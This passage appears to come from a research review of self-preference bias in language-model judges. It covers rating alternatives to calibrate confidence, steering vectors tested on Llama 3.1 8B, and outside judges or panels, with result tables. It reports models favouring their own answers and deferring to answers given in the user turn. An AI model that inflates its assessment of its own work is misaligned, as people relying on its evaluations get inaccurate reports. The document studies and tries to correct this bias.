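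Their remedy has the model generate alternatives to its answer and rate each one in a separate prompt. If $f(c_0)$ is the rating of the original answer, the corrected rating is

$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\!\left(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_{c}f(c)\,u_c\,v_c\right)}$$

where the sum runs over the alternatives. The weight $u_c$ is smaller for an alternative that repeats another, and $v_c$ is smaller for one that doesn't contradict the original answer. A small language model estimates both. The maximum ensures that the correction never raises a rating.

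Suppose a model rates "Sydney" 0.9, "Canberra" 0.6 and "Melbourne" 0.3. Dividing by the total of 1.8 lowers the rating of "Sydney" to 0.5. If the model also rates its answer to another question 0.9, but the alternatives to that answer total 0.1, the rating stays at 0.9 because the total is 1. The correction can therefore improve the ranking of answers to different questions, whereas subtracting the same amount from every rating would leave the ranking unchanged.

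The full method averages the corrected rating with the share of newly sampled answers that agree with the original answer. The table shows ECE and then AUROC. The first four models answered 1,000 trivia questions, and the last two answered harder factual questions.

| Model | P(True) alone | Candidates rated together | Corrected by alternatives | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.387 / 0.720 | 0.538 / 0.596 | 0.084 / 0.806 | 0.177 / 0.835 |
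| Qwen3 8B | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.189 / 0.826 | 0.146 / 0.678 | 0.168 / 0.845 | 0.044 / 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.300 / 0.702 | 0.254 / 0.786 | 0.218 / 0.791 | 0.121 / 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.535 / 0.566 | 0.105 / 0.662 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

Correcting by alternatives lowered the ECE and raised the AUROC for all six models, so it did more than reduce confidence. Asking for several candidates and their ratings in one reply did worse than P(True) alone on AUROC for every model except Gemma. Wang and Stengel-Eskin explain that a model can make ratings in a single reply add up by simple arithmetic, which hides the contradictions that separate prompts reveal. (This version also used stated percentages instead of P(True), which may account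 for part of the difference.)

Without access to token probabilities, the full method gave GPT-4.1 an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.605. The ECE was much better than with P(True) alone, but the AUROC was slightly worse. For Gemini, both measures were better.

The full method used five alternatives and five samples, and took 32% more computation than drawing ten samples and measuring their agreement. Drawing 100 samples barely improved on drawing ten, and took 7.6 times as much computation as the full method.

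Wang and Stengel-Eskin didn't vary who had supposedly given an answer, so their results don't show that the method reduces ownership bias. Its effect on that bias would depend on where the alternatives appear. If the model's answer is in the assistant turn and the alternatives are in the user turn, the bias raises only the answer's rating. If they all appear in the same place and the bias multiplies every rating by the same factor, it cancels out. For example, if calibrated ratings of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 all grow by 30%, they become 0.91, 0.325 and 0.065, and dividing by their total of 1.3 restores the originals. If the bias instead adds the same amount to every rating, it doesn't cancel out. Adding 0.15 to each gives 0.85, 0.40 and 0.20, and dividing by their total of 1.45 gives about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.14, so the best answer's rating is now too low.

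The same reasoning suggests that showing alternatives could reduce the risk that a model defers to an answer in the user turn. A model that accepts whatever it reads there should overrate the alternatives too, unless the prompt credits only one of them to an expert. Sampling avoids both problems because the context contains no proposed answer when the model generates a new one. Neither half of the method helps with a firm misconception, because a model that is sure Australia's capital is "Sydney" will reject "Canberra" and keep answering "Sydney".

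### Steering the model's internal activity

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference from inside the model. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a majority of three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers looked for a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, that would stop Llama from choosing its own summary when it was the worse one. They calculated one vector from the average difference in activity between unbiased and biased choices, and found another by optimisation. They also fine-tuned the model on examples of preferred and rejected choices.

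The table shows the percentage of choices that each method reversed. Only the first column of percentages should be high. In the labelled versions, the prompt identified which summary was the judge's own. The last column is the net gain in correct choices for a hypothetical mix of 100 cases of each kind.

| Method | Own worse summary chosen | Own better summary chosen | Rival's better summary chosen | Net gain |
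|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | +30 |
| Averaged vector, unlabelled | 97% | 87% | 23% | −13 |
| Averaged vector, labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% | −16 |
| Optimised vector, unlabelled | 97% | 47% | 50% | 0 |
| Optimised vector, labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% | −138 |

The study emphasises that three of the vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified choices. But the averaged vectors also reversed nearly all the justified ones, so they mostly pushed the judge toward the other summary regardless of quality. Fine-tuning corrected fewer mistakes but did much less damage. It might work less well on new summaries, because the researchers say they trained on all examples of the three kinds, which may include the ones they tested.

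Reminding the judge about self-preference in the prompt corrected none of its unjustified choices. According to the paper's table, the reminder also reversed all of the justified ones. That combination would be strange, so that row may instead report the share of choices that stayed the same.

Steering adds little computation, but the developer needs access to the model's internal activity, which rules out most closed models. The study covers only one judge and one rival, and it does not control for weak judging. Roytburg and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, later argued that researchers should use such a control to choose the examples for building the vectors. Otherwise, a vector may reverse ordinary mistakes rather than bias.

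### Asking another model

One way to avoid a model's bias toward its own answers is to have a different model judge them. Mahbub and Feng recommend this and also suggest a majority vote among several judges, but they don't report an experiment on either.

An outside judge helps only if it judges well. Based on the control that Roytburg and colleagues used, replacing the model that wrote the answer with an equally weak outside judge would reduce the error by only about 3 points on average, though it could reduce it by around 20 for some of the larger judges. A stronger outside judge could help much more.

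A panel also needs members that make different mistakes. Suppose each of three outside judges picks the worse answer 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

$$3\times0.3^2\times0.7+0.3^3=0.216$$

or 21.6% of cases. If the three always make the same errors, the panel is wrong 30% of the time and costs three times as much as one judge. Including the author can be worse still. If the author picks its own worse answer 70% of the time and the two outsiders err independently at 30%, the majority is wrong in

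$$0.7\times(1-0.7^2)+0.3\times0.3^2=0.384$$

or 38.4% of cases. One outsider alone would do better.

Models from the same family are poor choices for such a panel because they may share both beliefs and style. Khullar and colleagues cite work by Spiliopoulou and colleagues in which models preferred the outputs of related models. Family relationships are easy to miss. Yang and colleagues say they excluded the families of their two reference judges from the models they tested, but one judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the tested models included two of Google's Gemma models.

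### Choosing a remedy

The remedies also differ in how well researchers have tested them.

| Remedy | Separates right from wrong better? | Control for weak judging |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation without a named author | Yes, for code | Same judge and same answers |
| Replacing two words | Mixed overall | Judges that wrote neither answer |
| Separate choices on five qualities | Not shown | Only a check on clearly unequal answers |
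| Rating alternatives and sampling again | Yes, for factual questions | Not applicable, since authorship didn't vary |
| Steering vectors | No, if the three kinds of case are equally common | None |
| Outside judge or panel | Depends on the judges | No direct test |

A model checking its own work should best start in a new conversation, because this takes little effort and has the strongest evidence behind it. Adding alternative answers makes sense for short factual questions, where a model can easily list several candidates. It is harder for a code patch, since two different patches can both be right. An outside judge is more useful when the model that wrote the answer is likely to repeat its mistake, as with a false belief about a capital city.

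Developers should measure a judge's bias before correcting it. Some judges, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the study by Yang and colleagues, already favour other models' answers, and a remedy that makes a judge less favourable to its own answers would increase that bias. The test should also use answers that the judge wrote itself, because the bias that Khullar and colleagues found in code ratings often nearly disappeared when the patches came from other models.
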